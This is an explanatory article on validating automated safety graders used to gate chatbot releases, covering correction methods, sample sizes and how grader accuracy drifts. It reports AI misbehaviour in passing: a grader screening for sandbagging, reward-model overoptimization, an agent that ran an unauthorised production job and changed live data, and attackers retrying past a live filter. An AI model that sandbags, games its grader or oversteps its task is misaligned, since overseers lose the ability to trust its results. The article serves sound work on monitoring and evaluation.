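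Prediction-powered inference requires the human-rated subset to be a random sample of the responses whose failure rate is being estimated. If the developer adds known violations to the subset, the average difference between human and grader scores no longer applies to the full set. The Rogan-Gladen correction can handle such a subset, provided the grader's recall and specificity are the same in the subset and the full set, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in a simulation. It is therefore the better choice when violations are overrepresented in the validation set, while prediction-powered inference is generally better when people have rated a random sample of the new version's own responses.

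A random subset can also contain no disagreements between the grader and the human raters. With a violation rate of 1%, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, this happens in about 30% of samples of 100 responses. The standard calculation then treats the grader as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the human-rated subset, one in each direction, and disclosing them. This keeps the interval from becoming far too narrow, though the 100 responses would still contain only about one violation.

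### How many human labels a grader is worth

The value of a grader depends on ρ², its squared correlation with the human labels. This is the share of the variation in those labels that the grader's scores can predict. The developer can average the predictable part over all N responses, but can average the rest only over the n that people have rated. If V is the variance of the human labels, the variance of the estimated rate is

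V[ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n]

With human labels alone, the variance would be V/n. The effective number of labels is the number of human labels that would alone give the same variance as the formula above, which is n/[1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]. With ρ² at 0.5 and 50 human labels among 1,000 responses, this is 50/(1 − 0.5 × 0.95), or about 95. Scoring a million responses instead of 1,000 would raise it only to about 100.

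Arawjo's evalstats software, released in 2026, reports this number along with intervals and tests based on prediction-powered inference. Arawjo's simulations suggest aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, where each human label is worth about one and a half labels. Below 0.2, Arawjo considers a grader too poor to be worth using.

These cutoffs are harder to meet when violations are rare, because ρ² is then roughly recall times precision, and precision falls as violations become rarer. The table gives ρ² for four graders at a 1% violation rate, and the most each human label could be worth if the grader scored an unlimited number of responses.

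| Recall | Specificity | ρ² | Most that one human label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 98% | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 99% | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.80 | 5.0 |

The grader in the first row, which matched the panel on 93% of responses, falls well below Arawjo's lower cutoff. Lee and colleagues' condition for using the Rogan-Gladen correction is similarly strict. By their formula, at a violation rate of 1%, a grader with equal recall and specificity needs more than 99% of both to beat having people label the same number of random responses without using the grader. The condition is easier to meet on Chatbot Arena, where the rates are much closer to 50%, but none of the seven models they tested as graders met it there. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

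### Planning the human ratings in advance

Kim applies the same reasoning to planning an evaluation. The grader rates every response, and people rate a subset that the developer selects with known probabilities. The estimate starts with a predicted human rating for every response. For each response that people rated, it adds the actual rating minus the predicted one, divided by the probability of selecting that response.

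Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection probabilities are correct. Here the developer sets the probabilities, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. The developer can also set higher probabilities for responses that the grader flagged, so that people read more of them.

If every response is equally likely to be selected, the number of human ratings needed is (1 − ρ²)/(1/T − ρ²/N), where T is the number needed without a grader and N is the number of grader ratings. In Kim's example, T is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. With 2,000 grader ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Adding more grader ratings cannot reduce the number below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.70).

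For the release gate, suppose the true violation rate is 0.5% and the developer wants about an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1%. Without a grader, the developer needs about 2,000 human labels. With 10,000 scores from a grader whose recall is 80% and specificity 99%, the developer needs about 1,620. The reduction is small because ρ², the squared correlation between grader scores and human labels, is only 0.23 when violations are this rare.

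Kim warns that overestimating ρ² in a pilot study will lead to too few human reviews. This can easily happen in safety work. If half the pilot responses were violations, the same grader would have a ρ² of 0.65, and the developer would plan for about 810 human labels, half the number needed.

### Why better statistics cannot save much more

A more sophisticated statistical method would not necessarily help. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many responses it scores.

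The proof assumes that people label a random sample and that both they and the grader give yes-or-no labels. The estimate must be right on average and use only those labels, with no information about the prompts. The grader must agree with people at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its own task. Under these conditions, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

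In a safety test, the model's accuracy is the share of its responses that are acceptable. If that share is 99%, any grader that agrees with people 99% of the time or less is "no more accurate than the model", so the limit applies to it. This includes the first three graders in the table but not the fourth, which agrees 99.8% of the time. A grader can be much more capable than the chatbot and still be subject to the limit, because the chatbot rarely gives an unsafe response.

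A grader comes close to the limit if it catches every violation and raises one false flag per violation. At the other extreme, when 1% of responses are violations, a program that flags 1% of responses at random agrees with people 98% of the time. Its flag rate is right on average, but ρ² is zero, so it saves no human labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated how many human labels a grader could save on two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (chatbot responses). With yes-or-no labels, it could save more than half only when leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Today's graders are far better, but the proof does not depend on which models are used. A developer can avoid the limit with a grader that makes far fewer errors than the model makes violations, which is most plausible when violations are easy to recognise. Having people read some kinds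 of response more often than others can also help, but in the paper's experiments this rarely saved more than half the labels for the strongest models.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within ranges suggested by the human labels. The resulting estimate is more precise but can be biased, meaning that it may not be right on average. The method reduced the average squared error by up to 9%, or up to 30% when combined with grouping responses by the grader's confidence. The gains were largest with few human labels. Before using the method in a release gate, a developer would need to check that the bias does not make unsafe versions look safe.

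### A certification test that allows for grader errors

The test in *Noisy but Valid* produces a pass-or-fail decision directly. It converts the limit on violations into a limit on flags, then lowers the flag limit to allow for sampling error in the flag rate, recall and specificity. The new version passes if its flag rate is below the lowered limit.

For the grader in the opening example, the 1% limit on violations becomes a 5.65% limit on flags. Allowing for error at the 5% level lowers that limit to about 3.5%. But this grader flags about 5% of acceptable responses, so even a chatbot with no violations would almost certainly fail. To give such a chatbot a 50% chance of passing, the developer would need to measure specificity on about 5,000 acceptable responses.

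Human labels alone would do better here. By the zero-failure bound, finding no violations in 299 random responses is enough to show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. A flawless chatbot would always pass this test.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when their test is more likely than human labels alone to certify an acceptable model. If the failure rate limit is 1% and the model's true rate is 0.5%, then by their formula a grader that catches every violation can wrongly flag at most about 0.5% of acceptable responses, and one that never wrongly flags a response must catch more than 80% of violations. The condition is much easier to meet at the 25% failure rate in one of their examples.

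The test's cap on the chance of certifying an unsafe model is only approximate, but the error shrinks with more data. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the test kept false certifications at about 5%. It certified acceptable models more often than a test using human labels alone when the grader was accurate, and less often when the grader was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually did better than the test. Feng and colleagues accept the weaker performance because their test shows how the grader's error rates affect the result, which helps a developer choose a better grader.

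Feng and colleagues also found a large gap between their test and an ideal version in which the grader's error rates are known exactly, so most of the difficulty lies in measuring the grader. The test relies on approximations that can be unreliable when failures are rare or the validation set is very small, and they suggest exact methods for such cases. They also require developers to choose the grader on separate data.

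### False releases and false blocks

A simple gate rule is to release the new version only if the upper confidence bound on its violation rate is below the limit. With a one-sided 95% bound, a version whose true rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. A false release is the release of a version whose true rate is at or above the limit, and a false block is holding back a version whose true rate is below it.

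The confidence level caps the risk of a false release, and the amount of data largely determines the risk of a false block. The table shows this for a 1% limit when people label random responses without a grader. Each row keeps the chance of a false release at or below 5%.

| Responses labelled | Violations allowed | False block if the true rate is 0.5% | False block if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
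| 299 | 0 | 78% | 45% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 43% | 2% |
| 1,693 | 10 | 23% | Under 1% |

A developer with 299 labels would hold back most versions whose failure rate is half the limit. If the developer used the estimate instead of the bound, perhaps under deadline pressure, a version exactly at the limit would pass about half the time. Collecting more labels or building a safer model reduces false blocks without adding false releases.

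Retesting also makes it more likely that a candidate passes by chance. If the developer tests five candidates in turn, each with a true rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%. The developer can prevent this by setting a stricter confidence level for the whole series.

### No worse than the last version

Some developers may prefer to compare the new version with the one already in use, especially when nobody can agree on an absolute limit. A non-inferiority gate passes the new version if the upper bound on the increase in the violation rate is below a margin fixed in advance.

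Finding "no significant difference" between the two versions doesn't show that the new one is as safe, just as it doesn't show that a grader agrees with a rater. Suppose people read 300 random responses from each version and find two violations from the old one and five from the new. The difference is far from significant, with a p-value of about 0.45. But the 95% interval for the change in the violation rate runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.7, so the new version's rate could be several times the old one's.

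The developer should set the margin according to how much harm it is willing to accept. If users send a million risky prompts a month, a margin of 0.1 percentage points allows up to 1,000 more violations a month. But if both versions have a true violation rate of 1%, an 80% chance of passing with that margin requires about 120,000 human labels per version, or the equivalent, compared with about 4,900 for a margin of 0.5 points. Running both versions on the same prompts can reduce these numbers, but the cost of labeling still gives the developer a strong incentive to choose a wider margin than is safe.

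Small increases can also add up. With a margin of 0.2 points, ten releases that each pass could together raise the violation rate by almost 2 points. Comparing every version with the same reference prevents this, as does keeping an absolute limit alongside the comparison.

Comparing two versions also requires correcting the grader's scores. If recall and specificity are the same for both versions, the gap between their flag rates is the gap between their true violation rates multiplied by J. For the opening grader, J is 0.65, so a margin of 0.5 points in the violation rate becomes about 0.33 points in the flag rate. If the grader's error rates differ between versions, the worse version can appear better. In a test on biology questions, Fiedler found that applying one model's error rates to both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

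A grader's scores still need correction even when they agree well with people's. Arawjo compared four topics whose student essays trained human raters had scored about equally. A group of six language models had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the human ratings, yet their raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction with 30 human-rated essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant. In 300 repetitions with different essays chosen for human rating, the corrected test found a significant difference 5% of the time, as expected by chance.

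In Arawjo's simulations with Likert ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect" (about 0.80 to 0.90 on several measures). This is probably because a consistent grader adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one version stands out.

### From 565 flags to a decision

The developer in the opening example has 565 flags among 10,000 responses, a limit of 1%, and a corrected estimate that could be between zero and 5%. Collecting thousands more labels to measure specificity would be wasteful, because specialists can read the flagged responses instead. They confirm 70 violations, so the developer no longer needs to know the grader's specificity.

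To estimate how many violations the grader missed, the specialists also read a random 2,000 of the 9,435 unflagged responses and find six violations. Scaling this up to all the unflagged responses gives about 28 missed violations, which brings the estimated total to 98 and the estimated failure rate to 0.98%. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1.2%. This is Kim's doubly robust design with a selection probability of 1 for flagged responses and about 0.21 for the rest.

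The old version's rate, measured the same way, is about 2%, so the new version would easily pass a non-inferiority gate. But it fails the 1% limit, and the developer does not release it.

After more safety training, the grader flags 528 of the next candidate's 10,000 responses to fresh prompts. The specialists confirm 30 of these as violations and find two more among 2,000 random unflagged responses, which suggests the grader missed about nine or ten in all. The estimated violation rate is 0.40%, with an upper bound of 0.54%. Because that bound relies on only two observed misses, the developer also calculates a more cautious one by adding separate 97.5% upper limits for the confirmed and missed violations. This gives 0.77%, so the candidate passes under either bound. It would still pass if the developer split the 5% risk of a false release between the two candidates.

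The raw flag rate barely changed between the two candidates, from 5.65% to 5.28%, although the estimated violation rate fell by more than half. The second decision took 2,528 human judgements, or about 84 hours at two minutes each. Reading the same number of responses at random would have given a standard error of about 0.12 points instead of 0.09, so without the grader, the same precision would have required roughly twice as many judgements.

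## Whether the check still holds for the next model

Suppose an automated grader flags 5% of an old chatbot's responses and 3% of the new version's, and never flags an acceptable one. When a panel checked the grader on the old version, its recall was 0.80, so the old violation rate was 5%/0.80, or 6.25%. The new version fails in less familiar ways, and the grader's recall on its responses is only 0.48, so the new violation rate is 3%/0.48, which is also 6.25%. Flags drop by 40%, although the violation rate is unchanged. Correcting the new flag rate with the old recall gives 3.75%, which still looks like a large improvement.

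Recall can fall even if the grader doesn't change. For example, the grader might catch 80% of familiar violations and 16% of unfamiliar ones in both versions of the model. If all of the old version's violations were familiar and half of the new version's are not, recall falls from 0.80 to 0.48. The panel's original check was accurate, but premise 3 of the argument for release, that the grader still matches the panel on the new version's responses, is false.

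A grader's agreement with human raters is less likely to hold for a new model if that model responds in ways that the validation set did not include. It is also less likely to hold if the developer trained the model against the same grader or a similar one, or picked it from many candidates because of the grader's score. The same is true if the grader is related to the model it judges.

### New kinds of response

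Even a change of style can make a grader miss violations. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested commonly used safety graders on the same dataset before and after small changes, such as in the style of the responses. The share of violations that a grader missed rose by up to 24 percentage points. In the opening example, a rise of that size would cut recall from 0.80 to 0.56 and the flag rate from 5% to 3.5%, which would account for most of the apparent improvement. Many changes would have a smaller effect, but safety training often alters a chatbot's tone along with its behaviour, so a new version is quite likely to differ in style.

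*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested how graders perform when the model being judged changes. It compared four graders with human labels on responses from four open-weight models, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. On answers to plain harmful requests, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-27B. Chance may explain part of this gap, because each combination of model and prompt type had only about 137 responses on average, and the paper chose this pair as an example.

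Accuracy was also low partly because the set contained only responses that another grader had already flagged, which meant it had few easy refusals. Graders may therefore do better than a coin toss on ordinary responses. But a better cut-off would not have solved the problem, because on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, one grader scored a harmful response above a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

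A grader's accuracy also varies between subjects. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared graders' scores with experts' scores on four kinds of task. With one simple set of instructions per task, GPT-4.1's average error was 3.8% of the rating scale for AI agents' attempts to order DNA, 9.8% for responses to harmful requests, 12.0% for biology answers and 13.4% for school essays. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error ranged from 6.0% to 26.3%. It did better than GPT-4o mini on the DNA orders and worse on the biology answers, so a developer who chose between them on one of these tasks could easily have picked the less accurate grader for the other. These are older models, and some of the tasks may be easier to score than others. Even so, Dev and colleagues sensibly urge developers to validate graders against experts in the relevant subject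 before using them.

Some graders work well on subjects missing from their training data. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic tested this with self-assessment, its method of having Claude check its own conversations for misuse. When the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category barely fell, and it stayed above 80% for fraud. This is encouraging, but a large language model's pretraining data already includes a lot about fraud, and a new version's mistakes may be less familiar.

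### Training against the grader

When a developer trains a model to get better scores from a grader, the violations the grader can recognise tend to disappear first. Suppose the old version produces 100 violations in 10,000 responses, and the grader catches 80. Training removes three quarters of those 80 and none of the other 20. The new version then has 40 violations, and the grader catches 20 of them.

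The model has become much safer, but flags have fallen by 75% and violations by only 60%, so recall is now 50%. If the developer still assumes 80%, it will estimate 25 violations instead of 40. After another round of the same training, 25 violations remain and the grader catches five, but the developer will estimate about six in total. The old validation becomes less reliable as training removes more violations.

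Training can also make a model worse, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to measure "true" quality cheaply, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models, the scores from both reward models rose at first. Then the large model's score began to fall while the smaller model's score kept rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

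One of their methods was to generate n responses and keep the one the grader scored highest. The true score then roughly followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far this selection moves the chatbot's responses from the original ones (d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n). α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects the damage done by the grader's errors. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when the developer keeps the best of about 150 responses, and falls to 0.81 with the best of 10,000.

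More recent evidence comes from attacks, in which someone repeatedly adjusts a request to get a harmful response. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attack methods and found that people did not rate later responses as clearly more harmful than early ones. The graders' scores did not rise consistently either, so this pattern differs from the one Gao and colleagues found. The result suggests that a method can use a lot of computing power without producing much that people would recognise as harm.

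Anthropic's self-assessment method shows how much weaker a grader can be against someone who keeps trying. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested the method as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see when they were blocked and try something else. In another test, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations on Claude Fable 5. A filter that stopped the same share of attacks would have cut the success rate to about 17%, though this comparison is rough because the two tests differ in other ways. Anthropic instead runs the method in the background, where attackers get no such feedback. Training a chatbot against a grader gives the chatbot such feedback on every response, though without any intention to deceive.

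### Picking the best of many candidates

A developer can run into the same problem without training against the grader. Suppose it has 20 candidate versions, all with a true violation rate of 2%. The grader's recall varies with the candidates' styles, with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the average flag rate is 1.4%. The candidate with the lowest flag rate will typically be the one for which the grader's recall is lowest, at about 0.55. Its flag rate will be about 1.1%, so it will look a fifth safer than average.

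Luck in the choice of prompts adds to this. If the developer tested each candidate on 2,000 prompts, and the grader's recall was the same for all of them, the best-scoring of the 20 would still look about a third safer than average. Testing that candidate on fresh prompts would remove this luck, but it would not correct for differences in recall, because the grader would miss the same kinds of violation again.

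Real candidates differ in safety, and choosing by score usually favours the safer ones. As a rough rule, if half of the variation in flag rates comes from real differences in safety, about half of the winner's apparent lead is real. Choosing among 20 candidates also applies far less pressure than training on millions of scored responses.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found a clear case of selection by score in red teaming. One attack method tries a request up to 10,000 times with small random variations and keeps the response that a grader scores as most harmful. If a grader wrongly flags just one harmless response in 1,000, it is almost certain to flag at least one in 10,000. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to the grader, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct. A developer looking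 for the safest candidate selects for missed violations instead of false alarms.

### A grader related to the model it judges

Companies often use their own models as graders. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes safety evaluations in which the company's models grade Claude's responses and people review the results as an additional check. But Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers on wellbeing lists using models to grade themselves or related models as a common fault.

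*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes an example from the model's system card. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade transcripts for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A researcher read the sampled transcripts that Sonnet had scored as suspicious and found no explicit sandbagging. Because the researcher read only those transcripts, the check could not reveal sandbagging that Sonnet had missed, and Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected.

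The most obvious worry is favouritism. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a test of whether Claude models give a transcript a better score when told that Claude wrote it. The effect was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, larger for Sonnet 4.6, and largest for Haiku 4.5, an earlier and smaller model. So favouritism towards the name "Claude" is probably a minor problem in the stronger models.

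Shared blind spots are harder to rule out, and a test that changes only the author's name can't detect them. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) provides some evidence about them. The team inserted failures, such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions, into records of real AI coding sessions. Sixteen models scored 2,904 of these records from 1 to 10 for the severity of the failures. The reference scores came from several models that were told which failure had been inserted, and that scored and reviewed each record. Apollo Research adjusted this process until it matched the team's judgement in 99 of 100 cases, but the study still measures agreement with other models more than agreement with people.

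Models from the same company often made the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors was as high as 0.78 for two Claude models and 0.76 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Averaging two graders with errors of the same size would cut the typical error by 29% if the errors were independent, but by only 6% if their correlation were 0.78. The best combinations in the study always mixed models from different companies.

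These correlations are between graders, so they don't prove that a Claude grader misses a Claude agent's failures more often than another agent's. But it wouldn't be surprising if it did, because a model that treats an unauthorised action as minor when grading may also be more likely to take that action as an agent.

Self-assessment ties the grader most closely to the model being graded, because the model that had the conversation also grades it. Zhang and colleagues point out that the assessments therefore improve as Claude does. In a test of four sizes of model, according to 凤凰网, recall ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, with 1% false positives at every size. This is a strong argument for the method, but it also means that every new version of Claude is a new grader, and the recall measured on one version may be far too high or too low for the next.

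These tests used a stronger classifier as the reference, not a human panel. Anthropic had also trained the models to imitate assessments by Claude Mythos Preview, as 凤凰网 describes, so the recall figures may partly reflect how well one Claude model learned to copy another. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has found large-scale misuse that no other method had identified. This is good evidence that the method is useful and that the other methods were missing harm.

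### When the grader or the standard changes

Developers also replace their graders, usually with better ones. Apollo Research found that models differ in how severely they judge, with Claude models tending to give lower scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash higher ones. Newer and larger models were closer to the reference scores on average, but a better grader can still give very different results with an old cut-off.

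The table shows two of the study's examples. In one, an agent was supposed to fix a bug and write tests, but ran a full production process and changed live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token in a file after correctly noting that tokens of this type are public.

| Grader | Unauthorised production run | Public website token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
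| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If a developer flags every score of 7 or above, switching the grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro would cause the developer to miss the production run, even though Apollo Research recommends the newer model over the older one. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would add a false alarm about the token. With a cut-off of 5, switching from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would catch a production run that the older model missed, and the agent might suddenly appear less safe. Apollo Research chose these cases to illustrate differences between models, so they don't show how often an upgrade changes a verdict. A developer can measure that by running both graders on the same responses, and can then choose a new cut-off if necessary.

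Rewriting the grader's instructions can matter as much as replacing the model. Dev and colleagues had a language model make the instructions more detailed. On school essays, GPT-4.1's error barely changed, from 13.4% of the scale to 13.1%. On responses to harmful requests, it rose from 9.8% to 43.6%, which a test on essays alone would not have revealed.

If the developer changes the safety standard, for example to allow more detailed advice about medicines, updating the grader's instructions may not change its verdicts enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested graders on human-labelled safety data in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean, and found that they largely kept applying their own standard of safety even when told to apply a different policy. A grader may therefore have agreed with the panel only because the old standard was close to its own. After a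 policy change, the panel has to relabel responses under the new rules, and the developer has to check whether the grader's verdicts changed accordingly.

### Reading the new version's own responses

The most reliable remedy is to have people rate a fresh sample of every candidate's responses. This works against all four causes because it tests the grader on the responses that the release decision is about. The sample has to include responses that the grader did not flag. If the developer is choosing among several candidates, the sample should also include the winner's responses, collected after the choice, to prompts that were not used to make it.

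The sample can be smaller than the original validation set if it only needs to detect a collapse in recall. Suppose it contains 20 violations. The grader should catch about 16 of them if its recall is 0.80, and nine or ten if its recall is 0.48. If the developer treats 12 or fewer catches as a sign of trouble, it has about a 90% chance of noticing the fall to 0.48 and a 3% chance of a false alarm. But it has only a 23% chance of noticing a fall to 0.70.

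Finding 20 violations takes about 320 random responses when the violation rate is 6.25% and about 2,000 when it is 1%, which is why developers are tempted to skip this step.

A fresh sample still can't reveal mistakes that the raters share with the grader, and training may have made wrong answers persuasive enough to fool both.

### Held-out graders, anchor sets and expiry dates

A held-out grader is one that the developer never uses for training or for choosing candidates. If the main grader's flags fall by 75% and the held-out grader's by only 30%, the model has probably learned to avoid the main grader's flags in particular. Comparing the two graders takes little effort and can warn of problems caused by training or selection. Meta did something similar when it tracked Llama 2-Chat with a second reward model and used GPT-4 to compare it with ChatGPT.

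A held-out grader is much less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the main one. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the four graders were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other graders got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two ranges would have been about the same. Choosing a held-out grader from a different company reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. The grader also stops being held out once the developer starts rejecting candidates because of its verdicts, since that also selects candidates by score.

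An anchor set is a fixed collection of responses with carefully settled labels, which the developer gives to every new grader and every new panel. Without one, the developer can't tell whether agreement fell because the grader changed, the raters became stricter or the new model's responses are harder to judge. If a new panel finds 60 violations in an anchor set where the old panel found 45, the new panel is stricter.

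Anchors also make it easier to compare two graders. Suppose a new grader passes 12 anchors that the old one flagged, and flags three that the old one passed. If the two graders were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The settled labels then show which of the 15 changes were mistakes. Anchor sets work best when they include many responses near the cut-off, where verdicts are most likely to change.

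The anchors are old responses, so they cannot reveal new kinds of violation or the effects of training and selection. A grader can judge every anchor correctly and still miss half of the new version's violations. Developers should keep anchors out of the training data for both the chatbot and the grader.

The last remedy is to give each validation an expiry rule that states in advance what changes will end it. The rule keeps a team from relying on an old result just because nobody remembered to question it, though it doesn't detect problems itself. The next table gives one possible set of rules.

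| Change since the last validation | What to do before relying on the grader |
|---|---|
| New grader model, instructions or cut-off | Rerun the anchor set, and rate a fresh sample if verdicts have moved |
| New safety standard | Relabel the anchors and repeat the full validation |
| Training or selection with this grader or a related one | Rate a fresh sample that includes many unflagged responses |
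| New base model, language, subject or set of tools | Repeat the full validation |
| No known change for six months | Rerun the anchor set and rate a small fresh sample |

The last row is there because some changes happen without the developer's knowledge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* notes that companies often update or withdraw their models without notice, which could affect any grader a developer rents from another company. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* adds that slang, politics and threats change, so a grader can become outdated even if nobody modifies it. Six months is an arbitrary period, and a product that faces determined attackers may need a shorter one.

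### When an old validation is good enough

Requiring a full validation for every release would leave specialists less time to look for new dangers, because they would have to confirm that the grader still works after even trivial updates. A strict rule could also encourage developers to bundle many changes into one large release, which would make any problem harder to trace.

Reusing an earlier check is easiest to justify when an update leaves most responses unchanged. Suppose a developer turns off random variation in the chatbot's output and runs 10,000 test prompts through both versions. If 9,700 responses are identical, everything people learned about those responses still applies. They need to read only the 300 that changed, which takes ten hours at two minutes each. This comparison covers only the test prompts, so it is convincing only if they include the situations the update was meant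 to affect.

When more responses have changed, the developer can calculate how far recall would have to fall to change the decision. Suppose the limit on the violation rate is 1%, and specialists have confirmed 30 violations among the grader's flags on 10,000 responses. The true rate would reach 1% only if recall fell to 30%, or to about 41% after allowing for sampling error in the 30. If the last validation put recall at 80%, it could fall by about 39 points before the decision changed, well over the 24-point fall that Eiras and colleagues found. With 70 confirmed violations, a fall to 70% would reach the limit, so the developer should not rely on the old recall figure.

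An old validation can be good enough to show that a new version is well within an absolute limit, but not that it is safer than the version before, which needs much stronger support. If confirmed violations fall from 1.0% of responses to 0.9%, a drop in the grader's recall from 0.80 to 0.72 would explain the whole difference.

Earlier checks also help. If recall stayed between 78% and 84% through five updates of the same kind, the developer has some reason to expect the same of the sixth. But with only five updates, the chance that such an update causes a serious fall in recall could still be as high as 45%, by the zero-failure bound. These checks are also weak evidence about a different kind of change, such as a new base model or the first round of training against the grader.

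Small changes add up, so the developer should compare the new version with the one on which people last checked the grader, not with the previous week's release.
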